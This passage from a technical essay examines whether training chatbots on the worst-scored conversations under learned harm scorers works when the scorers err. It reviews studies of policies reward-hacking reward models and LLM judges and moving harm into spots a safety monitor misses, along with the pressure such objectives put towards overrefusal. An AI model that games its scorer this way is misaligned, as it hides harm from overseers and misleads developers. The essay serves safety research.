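| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

The assistant has more chances to produce harm in a longer conversation, which probably doesn't fully explain the increase. Four independent chances at Llama's single-turn rate would produce harm in about 34% of conversations, far below 86%.

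The table measures how often assistants complied, as classified by WildGuard, not how often harm scorers make mistakes. A second experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to measuring those mistakes. Guard models checked the full dialogue at every turn, and whenever one flagged something, a warning was added to the assistant's instructions. With Llama-3.1-8B, two generations of Llama Guard still left harmful content in 52 to 61% of conversations. A newer guard, GPT-oss-safeguard, reduced this to 30% when it screened users' messages, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 9% to 55%. Some of the remaining harm came from cases the guards missed, and some came from the assistant producing harmful content despite a warning.

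The team then trained a small monitor, TrajSafe, on whole conversations. It reduced harm to 10%, with refusals at 12%. On conversations adapted from a separate collection of harmful tasks, harm was 15% with TrajSafe and 33% with the best guard. TrajSafe could also ask about the user's intent or redirect the assistant, so some of its advantage may come from better interventions rather than better detection. Still, it is unlikely to have done so well unless the conversations contained usable signs of harm. Scorers may handle long conversations badly because their training data consists mostly of short exchanges, and developers can change that data.

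Results from commercial chatbots show a similar pattern, though they too measure the assistant's replies rather than a harm scorer's accuracy. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 98.7% and 78%. The multi-turn tests checked more things, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions, so conversation length explains only part of the gap.

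Sometimes the signs of harm are spread across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases where one conversation contains faint signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks harmless on its own. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about earlier safety concerns for ChatGPT to use in such cases. A scorer that reads one transcript at a time could not detect the connection. Judging a conversation by its worst turn doesn't help either if no single turn looks bad.

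All of this evidence is about how subtle the harm is. The objectives in HarmAmp were just as harmful when a user stated them in one sentence, and the assistants mostly refused those requests.

### Training changes the text

A scorer that starts out accurate can become less accurate as the policy changes. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model that had learned clinical psychologists' preferences. Over 200 training steps the reward kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39.

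The policy picked up habits that the reward model happened to favour. For example, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, but a counsellor who opens most replies this way is no longer paying much attention to the patient. Retraining the reward model on the habits the team found did not prevent reward hacking.

This experiment trained the policy on the average reward, and most of the decline was in style. The benchmark's score for how well the policy communicated as an AI fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. The experiment therefore shows a learned scorer becoming a worse measure of quality during training, but it provides little evidence about severe harm. One conjecture is that the problem might be worse in severe cases, because developers work hardest to change how a policy responds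 to them, and its replies there may move furthest from the scorer's training data.

Human labels may also be less reliable for some models' text than for others'. When psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated the severity of potential harm, their average deviation was 0.55 points for Claude 4 Sonnet's replies and 0.37 for GPT-5's. A developer who checks the reliability of labels on one model's text therefore can't assume it will be the same for the next model.

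### Blatant harm is easier to catch

A small test in *MHSafeEval* (2026) suggests that severity alone does not make scorers miss many plainly dangerous conversations. The test compared a language model's severity scores with two experts' verdicts on 100 counselling dialogues drawn from a benchmark of unsafe behaviour. The model caught 95% of the dialogues that both experts considered harmful, but the published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the harmless ones.

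Scorers also detected severe harm that built up slowly in a much longer case. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent weeks encouraging Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, and reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages.

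In 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. But alerts also seemed to depend on weeks of account history, so their absence does not show that a classifier rated the messages as safe.

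Scorers sometimes catch subtle harm. OpenAI has used AI judges to review real conversations, and some of the problems they found showed only in slight changes of tone or seemed imperceptible to the users. But these detections don't show what fraction of problems the judges missed, and judges with similar training may confidently miss the same ones.

Subtle severe harm is the main worry for tail training because it can stay outside the tail, as it did in the invented conversation about heart medication. Jafari and colleagues wrote their test messages on a grid of three levels of clinical severity by three levels of directness. Testing harm scorers on a similar grid, using replies for which experts had already agreed on the harm, would show whether accuracy falls with severity itself or only with subtlety.

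## What does selecting the worst scores do to the scorer's errors?

Picking the highest scores also picks overestimates, so a scorer's errors would be larger than usual in the tail even if it were equally accurate on every kind of conversation. How much this regressional Goodhart effect matters depends on how narrow the tail is and what kind of errors the scorer makes.

### How far a small error can grow

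Zhai and colleagues use a second definition of CVaR that makes the effect easy to bound. Suppose we change how much each conversation counts by giving it a weight $w$, where 1 is the normal weight. The weights must average 1, and none may exceed $1/\alpha$. CVaR is the largest average score that any such reweighting can produce:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(S) = \max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}[wS] \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \ \mathbb{E}[w] = 1$$

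The best choice of weights gives the full weight $1/\alpha$ to the worst-scored fraction $\alpha$ of conversations and zero to the rest. At $\alpha = 0.01$, each conversation in the tail has a weight of 100. The same factor $1/\alpha$ appears in the formula that Liu and colleagues use for training.

The scorer's errors count a hundred times too. As before, let $S = H + E$, where $H$ is true harm and $E$ is the error, and let $\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}|E|$ be the mean absolute error over all conversations. The average error inside the tail is $\mathbb{E}[wE]$, and no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$, so

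$$\big|\mathbb{E}[wE]\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}|E| \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

If a scorer is off by 0.005 on average, its average error in the worst 1% ($\alpha = 0.01$) can be as large as $0.005/0.01 = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 1$ (ordinary training on the mean), the limit is 0.005.

The tail error reaches the bound when all of the scorer's errors fall in the tail and have the same sign. For example, suppose a scorer is exactly right about 99% of conversations and scores the other 1% too high by 0.5. Its mean error is 0.005, but if the overrated conversations make up the worst-scored 1%, the tail average is off by 0.5. If the scorer were instead off by 0.005 on every conversation, the tail average would be off by at most 0.005. The bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\alpha$, because it is then above 1, and two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more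 than 1.

The same limit applies to the harm that a tail objective overlooks. Let $w_S$ be the weights that pick out the worst-scored conversations and $w_H$ the weights that pick out the most harmful ones. Choosing by score instead of by true harm loses

$$\mathbb{E}[w_H H] - \mathbb{E}[w_S H] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(w_S - w_H)E\big] \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

The first step holds because no weights give a higher average score than $w_S$, and the second because the two weights on any conversation differ by at most $1/\alpha$.

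In the ten invented conversations from earlier, the mean absolute error is 0.136, mostly because of the miss in conversation 6. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the bound is 0.68. The two worst-scored conversations score an average of 0.17 above their true harm, and their true harm averages 0.40 less than that of the two most harmful conversations. Both gaps are well within the bound.

Mathematicians usually state the result using the Wasserstein distance. For two equally long lists of numbers, this is the average gap between corresponding entries after sorting each list. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) gives a short proof that the CVaRs of two distributions differ by at most $1/\alpha$ times this distance. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) has the same result, but there $\alpha$ is the share outside the tail, so the factor is $1/(1-\alpha)$. The Wasserstein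 bound is at least as tight as the same bound with the unsorted gap, because sorting never increases the average gap, but it compares only the two tail averages. If a scorer gave the right set of scores to the wrong conversations, the distance would be zero and the tail averages would agree, but training would target the wrong conversations. A developer who checked only that the scores had the same distribution as human harm ratings would not notice.

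### A tail full of false alarms

When harm is rare, the mean error is a poor guide to a scorer's usefulness. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, with a true harm of 1 for those and 0 for the rest. A useless scorer that gives every conversation a 0 has a mean absolute error of only 0.001. A scorer that gives a 1 to 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, and a 0 to all others, is far more useful, but its mean error is about 0.010, or ten times as high.

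The scorer flags 10,890 conversations, but the worst-scored 1% holds only 10,000. Suppose the scorer gives the flagged conversations graded scores, but these scores don't separate real cases from false alarms. The worst-scored 1% then contains real cases and false alarms in about the same proportion as the whole flagged group.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 |
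| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| In the worst-scored 1% | about 826 | about 9,174 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 |

Selecting the worst scores helps find harm, which is about 83 times as common in the tail as in all conversations. But eleven of every twelve conversations in the tail are harmless. The 100 harmful conversations the classifier missed are outside the tail, so they get no weight, even if their number later grows.

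A narrower tail wouldn't help here, because the worst-scored 0.1% would have the same mix, with about 83 harmful and 917 harmless conversations. The share of harmful conversations in the tail depends on how well the scorer ranks the conversations it flags. The worst 1% would contain all 900 real cases if they all scored higher than every false alarm, but only 10 if they all scored lower. An F1 score doesn't measure this ranking, because it depends only on which conversations the scorer flags.

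A tail that mixes real harm with false alarms can teach the policy to refuse too often. A refusal gets a low harm score whether the request came from a poisoner or a novelist, so refusing both removes both from the tail. Average training with the same scorer would include the same false alarms in the same proportion, so the mix alone isn't an argument against a tail objective. The two objectives differ in how heavily they weigh harm against helpfulness.

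Suppose a developer rewards average helpfulness and subtracts a harm term. An answer to the novelist gets 0.5 for helpfulness and a harm score of 0.4, and a refusal gets zero for both. If the harm term is the average score, the net reward for answering is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, so the policy does better by answering. If the harm term is CVaR with $\alpha = 0.01$ and a cutoff of 0.1, the answer contributes $(0.4 - 0.1)/0.01 = 30$ to it. The net reward for answering is then $0.5 - 30 = -29.5$, so the policy does much better by refusing. The developer could divide the harm term by 100 to make answering the better choice again, but that would also make the penalty for real harm in the tail 100 times smaller.

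The harmful share of the worst 1% also falls as training succeeds. Suppose training eliminates 800 of the 900 detected harms and leaves the false alarms as they were. The worst 1% still contains 10,000 conversations, but now only about 99 of them are harmful. The objective still penalizes these conversations, because there is always a worst 1%. This example illustrates a pressure towards refusal but doesn't measure its effect. How far a real policy would drift depends on the reward for helpfulness and on the KL penalty.

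### How much of an extreme score is real?

The example above treats harm as all or nothing. To see how errors build up when harm varies by degree, suppose that true harm and the scorer's error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A negative value means less harm than average. The expected true harm of a conversation with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_E^2}\; s$$

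where $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of harm and error. Here both are 1, so the expected harm is half the score.

| Worst-scored fraction | Average score | Average true harm | Average harm if selected by true harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

The scorer's error averages zero over all conversations but 1.88 in the worst-scored 1%, where the average score is twice the average actual harm. Stricter selection still finds conversations that are more harmful on average, but only half of each increase in the average score reflects greater harm. If the error variance were 0.25 instead of 1, 80% of the increase would.

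The $\varepsilon/\alpha$ bound is very loose in this example. The mean absolute error is about 0.80, so the bound on the average error in the worst 1% is about 80, more than forty times the actual value.

Within the tail, however, the score tracks true harm less closely. The correlation between them is 0.71 over all conversations but only 0.30 in the worst-scored 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normally distributed errors, this correlation falls to zero as the tail shrinks, though extremely slowly. This matters for training because the CVaR gradient weights each tail conversation by how far its score exceeds the cutoff.

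Real errors are probably not independent of harm, and that can make selection much worse. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example in which true harm (their "utility") is again normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 when true harm is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A harm scorer with these errors would score every severe conversation correctly. But fewer than one in a thousand of the worst-scored 1% of conversations would have a true harm above 1, because ordinary conversations with overestimated harm would fill the tail. A developer who tested the scorer only on severe conversations would find no errors.

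### When the highest scores are all error

Selection can also fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem about this case. It assumes that harm and error are independent, that harm has a much lighter tail than the error, and that the error is "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, the cause is almost always one huge error rather than two fairly large ones. Under these assumptions,

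$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[H \mid H + E \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[H]$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is heavy enough, the average true harm of conversations scoring above the threshold $t$ approaches the average for all conversations as $t$ rises. Suppose true harm is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. Conversations that score above 10 then have an average true harm of about 0.2, and those that score above 100 have an average of about 0.02. If the errors were instead normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average above 10 would be about 5. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and harm has no upper limit, the average true harm rises without limit as $t$ rises.

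El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how closely a measure must correlate with the goal when the measure's errors have thick tails. At a correlation of 0.9, they advise selecting at least about the top 49% of cases. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. No harm scorer comes close to that correlation, so it matters whether harm scorers' errors have thick tails.

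The theorem by Kwa and colleagues doesn't apply to a harm score that is a probability. If true harm is also on a scale from 0 to 1, the error can't exceed 1, so it can't have a heavy tail, and the threshold can't rise past 1. A bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result, as Kwa and colleagues point out, but it doesn't prevent ordinary failures. In the million-conversation example, no score exceeded 1, and 92% of the tail was still harmless.

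A ceiling on the score also hides differences in severity. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If a developer clips its reward to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to take huge losses into account. Similarly, a reply that upsets one user and a reply that helps someone kill hundreds might both score 0.99, so a tail objective would treat them alike.

Some scorers, including the Safe RLHF cost model, have no maximum score. The available evidence on unbounded reward models suggests light tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They then searched for token strings with extreme rewards. If a policy produced the highest-reward string from this search 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of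 13.35. However, the tails of the scores are only suggestive evidence about the tails of the errors, and Starling scores answers in general rather than harm specifically.

If the tails are heavy, small samples are unreliable too. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) proves error bounds for models trained by minimizing CVaR on a sample, and these bounds also grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$. The paper also shows that a single extreme observation can reverse which of two models looks better, even if one is clearly better in the population. A reversal becomes less likely as the sample grows, but even a large gap between the models doesn't rule it out.

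### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The main theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount while incurring almost no KL penalty. Suppose the starting model's reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, so that one response in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand gains about 2 in average reward, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.006. If those rewards are errors, the gain reflects no real improvement.

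Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases in a rare response's probability. In the example just given, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 0.69, more than a hundred times the KL divergence. They prove that limiting this divergence keeps reward inflation finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, it also kept the training reward closer to a separate "gold" reward than the KL penalty did.

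A tail objective on harm scores blocks this route without any change to the penalty. To exploit heavy-tailed errors while incurring little penalty, a policy has to make a few responses look extraordinarily safe. That would lower the average harm score but leave the worst-scored fraction almost unchanged. To lower CVaR, the policy has to change its scores on the worst conversations. Tail training therefore amplifies errors that make conversations look too harmful, and it does not reward responses for looking safer than the cutoff.

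### What wrong labels do to tail training

Zhai and colleagues give direct experimental evidence that errors hurt tail training more than average training, though they tested classifiers, not chatbots. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. They compared training on the average loss with training on CVaR, and measured accuracy overall and for the worst-off of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

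On the original data, CVaR training gave lower accuracy than average training on both measures, even though a tail objective is meant to help the worst-off group. Accuracy also fluctuated during training while the CVaR loss fell steadily. The algorithm was minimizing its objective as intended, so the problem was in what the objective rewarded.

The team tested whether outliers were responsible by training a model on the average loss, removing the 200 examples with the highest loss, and training again from scratch. After five rounds they had removed 1,000 examples. CVaR training on the remaining 4,049 was accurate and stable. This suggests that outliers were responsible, but some of the removed examples were probably correct and merely unusual, so removing them may also have made the task easier.

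The next test was better controlled because the team introduced the errors themselves, flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data at random. Average training got only slightly worse, while CVaR training lost much of its accuracy and became unstable again. A model that has learned the right pattern has a high loss on mislabelled examples, so those examples are concentrated in the tail.

When a developer trains a chatbot on harm scores, a false alarm likewise puts a harmless conversation in the tail. Random label flips have no pattern, so a classifier can lower its loss on them only by memorizing them. But a harm scorer's false alarms often share a topic, a choice of words or some other pattern that the chatbot can learn to avoid.

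### Discarding the highest losses

As a remedy, Zhai and colleagues propose DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization). In each batch, it discards the small share of examples with the highest losses and computes CVaR on the rest. With a batch of 1,000, a discarded share of 1% and $\alpha = 0.1$, it drops the 10 examples with the highest losses and trains on the next 99.

They tested it on COMPAS and two larger datasets. The task in CelebA is to recognize blond hair in about 163,000 photographs of faces, and the task in CivilComments is to detect toxicity in about 269,000 online comments. The table gives percent accuracy for the worst-off group, with 95% confidence intervals.

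| Dataset | Average training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 0.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 72.2 ± 3.1 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 ± 2.5 | 63.9 ± 4.4 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |

On CelebA, CVaR helped the worst-off group a lot even without trimming, though average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%. Errors in the tail therefore don't always outweigh the benefit of training on it. On CivilComments, the task closest to harm scoring, plain CVaR did no better than training on the average loss. DORO scored highest on all three datasets, but on CivilComments its interval overlaps with those of the other two methods. Zhai and colleagues also chose the final models using group labels in the validation data, which a developer often wouldn't have.

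Trimming also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs was 11.5 points with CVaR, 4.0 with DORO and 0.7 with training on the average loss.

The experiments that varied $\alpha$ and the share of data discarded are more relevant to very narrow tails. The smallest group in CelebA is about 0.8% of the data, so in theory $\alpha = 0.008$ should protect every group. But worst-group accuracy was highest at a much larger $\alpha$, 0.25 for DORO. The best share to discard was 0.5%, which Zhai and colleagues think is close to the dataset's real error rate. Discarding too much lowered both average and worst-group accuracy.

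Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that the algorithm can discard the wrong examples. In their counterexample, the task is to estimate the centre of a cloud of points in many dimensions. Most of the points are genuine, and a small share are outliers that all sit at one spot. Both groups lie at nearly the same distance from the true centre. The outliers pull the first estimate slightly towards themselves, so the points farthest from the estimate are genuine ones on the opposite side. The algorithm discards those, the next estimate moves closer to the outliers, and the process repeats.

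Zhai and colleagues prove guarantees for the ideal solution to their objective, but not for the algorithm that searches for it, so Li and colleagues regard the algorithm as a heuristic. The guarantee is also weak for narrow tails because it still contains the factor $1/\alpha$. In Li and colleagues' version, if a share $\delta$ of the data is corrupt and $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square loss on clean data, the excess CVaR is at most $4\sigma\sqrt{\delta}/\alpha$. With $\delta = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this bound is about $28\sigma$, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

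They attribute the difficulty to a conflict between the aims of robust statistics and CVaR. Robust statistics protects an estimate by reducing the influence of extreme cases, while CVaR uses only those cases, so they describe it as "the opposite of robust estimation".

This conflict is acute for harm scores because the most extreme cases are the ones a developer most wants to train on. Suppose a developer discards the 1,000 worst-scored conversations (0.1%) in the million-conversation example. If real cases and false alarms are spread evenly across the flagged scores, this removes about 83 real cases and 917 false alarms, leaving the mix among the remaining flagged conversations unchanged. If the scorer ranks well and puts all 900 detected harms at the top, trimming removes them all. Trimming improves the mix only if false alarms are more common among the very highest scores than among the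 other flagged conversations. This is true of flipped labels, but there is no reason to expect it of a good harm scorer.

Mulumudi and colleagues offer an alternative to discarding particular examples. Their method caps extreme losses, splits the data into blocks, computes the CVaR objective in each block, and takes the median. One wildly wrong score can then distort only its own block, but one genuine catastrophe also appears in only one block, so it may barely affect the median. The method also wouldn't help much with thousands of false alarms on the same topic, because they would appear in every block.

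### Errors that do little damage

Not every scorer error misleads training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by how they affect the true reward a policy reaches. Its analysis uses the policy gradient, which favours responses with above-average rewards and has the largest effect on responses that are already likely.

Many errors therefore hardly matter. A response whose reward is below the policy's starting average generally loses probability, whether the reward is slightly too low or far too low. Errors on responses that the policy almost never gives also have little effect.

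Some errors even help. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre but more likely one had 0.8, and all the others had −1. The policy first settled on the mediocre response and was slow to leave it. When the researchers wrongly gave that response −1 as well, the policy went straight to the best one. A similar effect appeared when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, the model could end up learning only the easy one when it got half credit for each, but could learn both when it got credit only for following both.

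For harm scores, this suggests that misses are usually worse than false alarms. A miss gives a harmful response a good reward, so training can make that response more likely. A false alarm on a vague or mediocre answer may do no harm, and may even push the policy towards a better one. A false alarm does damage when it flags the best available answer, such as a careful, helpful answer on a sensitive topic, because training then moves the policy away from it.

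Shang and colleagues used the theory to build a measure of reward-model accuracy that ignores the errors least likely to matter. They tested it by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model in place of the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer therefore still can't tell from a scorer's measured accuracy how well training on it will go.

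The proofs also assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and training on the average reward. A tail objective weakens both of the reassurances above. The CVaR gradient gives more weight to conversations that score further above the cutoff, so it matters how much a score is exaggerated. Rare errors also matter more. If a scorer wrongly gives very high harm scores to 0.5% of conversations, the average barely changes, but those conversations make up half of the worst 1%.

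## Does training remove the harm or move it where the scorer cannot see it?

The scorer's misses may not stay as rare as they were before training. A policy can lower its harm score by doing less harm or by doing harm that the scorer fails to recognize, and both changes earn the same reward. In the second case, a developer who watches only the scores sees steady improvement while the missed harm grows.

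### Why both changes earn the same reward

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the simplest case, in which a fixed checker accepts or rejects each response. They have mathematics and code in mind, but the argument carries over to harm if "accepted" means that the scorer rates a response as safe. Let $p$ be the probability that the scorer accepts a response, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are actually harmful. The expected reward is then

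$$p = \underbrace{p(1-q)}_{\text{safe responses}} + \underbrace{pq}_{\text{misses}}$$

The reward depends only on $p$, the share of responses the classifier passes, and ignores $q$, the share of passed responses that are harmful. Suppose training raises $p$ from 60% to 70% while $q$ rises from 20% to 40%. The reward improves, but safe responses that pass fall from 48% to 42% of all responses, and harmful responses that pass rise from 12% to 28%.

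Moya and colleagues identify two forces that affect $q$. Misses contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so common misses tend to become more common. Training on good responses can also make misses more common, if the changes that favor good responses over rejected ones favor misses even more. This spillover can also work in the opposite direction and hold misses back. In one of their simulations, good responses became steadily more common when $q$ started at 10%. When it started at 30%, they increased and then declined, and when it started at 50%, they declined throughout.

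We cannot tell from the scores whether training removes the harm or moves it where the scorer cannot see it. Moya and colleagues prove that the whole training record, including every prompt, response, score and gradient, would look the same if all the accepted responses were good.

Training can shift a policy toward harm that the scorer misses, even if the policy has no intent to evade it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the training signal as the adversary in such cases of adversarial Goodhart. A policy's responses vary at random, and some harmful ones happen to use wording that scores better. Each update makes that wording slightly more common, and after a few hundred updates the result can look like a strategy. Filtering has a similar effect when a developer trains on user approval and removes only the conversations that a harm judge flags, because the harmful conversations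 that the judge misses stay in the data.

Moya and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace digits according to rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The team had designed the task to invite this failure and had first trained the model on examples that included copied hints.

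*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used a more natural task, school mathematics problems. A language-model judge without the reference solution estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the reward was based on that estimate. The table shows results for a half-billion-parameter policy on problems it had not trained on.

| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after 150 steps | Answers correct, before and after |
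|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Training on the true answers didn't detectably help this small policy either, so the flat accuracy in the last row is weak evidence against the judge. The falls in the other two rows are harder to explain this way. The judge's errors were also ordinary. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted an answer from a larger policy in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, policies exploited the more accurate judges less. Wang used no KL penalty, which probably made exploitation easier.

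### What a tail objective does to a miss

A tail objective treats misses differently from an average one. The comparison below is a derivation from the training formulas, not an experimental result.

In the earlier example, the classifier confidently missed the harmful conversation about heart medication, giving it a harm score of 0.02. Training on the average with a baseline slightly reinforces that conversation, while a tail objective with a hard cutoff at 0.30 gives it zero weight.

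This makes the two objectives look more different than they are, because the positive push depends on the baseline. Without a baseline, average training would give the conversation a small negative push of 0.02, but the expected gradient would not change. Luo and Delage describe a version of the tail objective, return capping, that also rewards the miss. It raises every harm score below the cutoff to the cutoff and trains on all the conversations, so the miss gets the best possible reward, along with every other conversation outside the tail.

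The objectives do differ in how they rank responses below the cutoff. If a careful, candid answer about heart medication scores 0.20, training on the average score would rank a harmful answer that scores 0.02 above it. The tail objective ranks the two equally, so it does not push the policy to replace candid answers with smooth harmful ones.

Harm can still reach the blind spot by displacement. When training makes a flagged response less likely, that probability has to go to other responses, and some of those may be misses. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out where it goes when training only penalizes. A language model computes its probabilities from numbers called logits. If it penalizes an option $f$ with probability $\pi_f$, the logits change in proportion to

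$$\Delta z_f = -\pi_f(1-\pi_f), \qquad \Delta z_v = \pi_v\,\pi_f \quad \text{for every other option } v$$

When training penalizes one option, the others gain probability in proportion to how likely they already are. Zhu and colleagues derived this for single tokens, but we can apply it to three whole responses to one harmful prompt. The table shows the effect of one large step that penalizes only the first response.

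| Response | Harm score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful answer | 0.90 | 50% | 41% |
| Harmful answer that the scorer misses | 0.02 | 30% | 36% |
| Refusal | 0.01 | 20% | 23% |

The missed answer has zero weight and still becomes more common, although the total probability of a harmful answer falls from 80% to 77%. If the missed answer had started at 5% and the refusal at 45%, the same step would have left the missed answer at about 5% and raised the refusal to 56%. Displacement is therefore dangerous mainly on prompts where a missed answer is already one of the policy's most likely responses. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) reports a related effect, in which penalizing an unlikely token can shift probability towards the model's most likely token. This helps if that token leads to a refusal but hurts if it leads to a missed answer.

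Tail training does not steer the probability it removes from the worst answers towards good ones, because good answers have zero weight too. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success". In one of the paper's tests, an agent had to cross a maze by either a long, safe route or a short one where a guard sometimes demanded a large payment. Standard training on the worst 5% of episodes failed to teach it the long route, because successful trips along that route were never among the worst 5%.

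A language model starts with better behavior than that agent, which can help a lot. Zhu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model only by penalizing its wrong answers. Its single-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% that ordinary PPO reached, so much of the probability taken from wrong answers must have gone to correct ones. But the reward came from an automatic check against known solutions, which few wrong answers could pass.

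Some versions of tail training also directly reward disguised harm. RA-RLHF makes some of the text in the tail more likely, so it can reinforce a harmful response just because it is less blatant than the rest of the tail.

### Concentration and escape

In the earlier example of a million conversations, the scorer caught 900 harmful ones and missed 100. Training could change those numbers in two quite different ways.

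| | Caught harm | Missed harm | Total | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| After training, with concentration | 90 | 80 | 170 | 47% |
| After training, with escape | 90 | 200 | 290 | 69% |

The amount of missed harm falls under concentration and rises under escape, but its share of the remaining harm goes up sharply in both cases. A developer who tracked only that share could therefore mistake concentration for escape. A developer who tracked only total harm could overlook escape, because the total still falls by 71% when escape occurs.

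Training can still leave users better off if the scorer misses more harmful responses but there are fewer harmful responses overall, unless the extra misses are unusually severe. But this shift weakens later safeguards. If the company also uses the scorer to monitor conversations after release, the monitor won't flag most of the remaining harm.

### A safety judge called Jev

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities while training chatbots on harm scores. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability of an answer to a fixed question instead of writing text. They asked it whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society.

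Systems that use such judges often accept confident verdicts and send uncertain ones to a more expensive model. Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 test items. A confident miss is then a harmful response to which Jev gives a harm probability of 0.07 or less, so no other model checks it.

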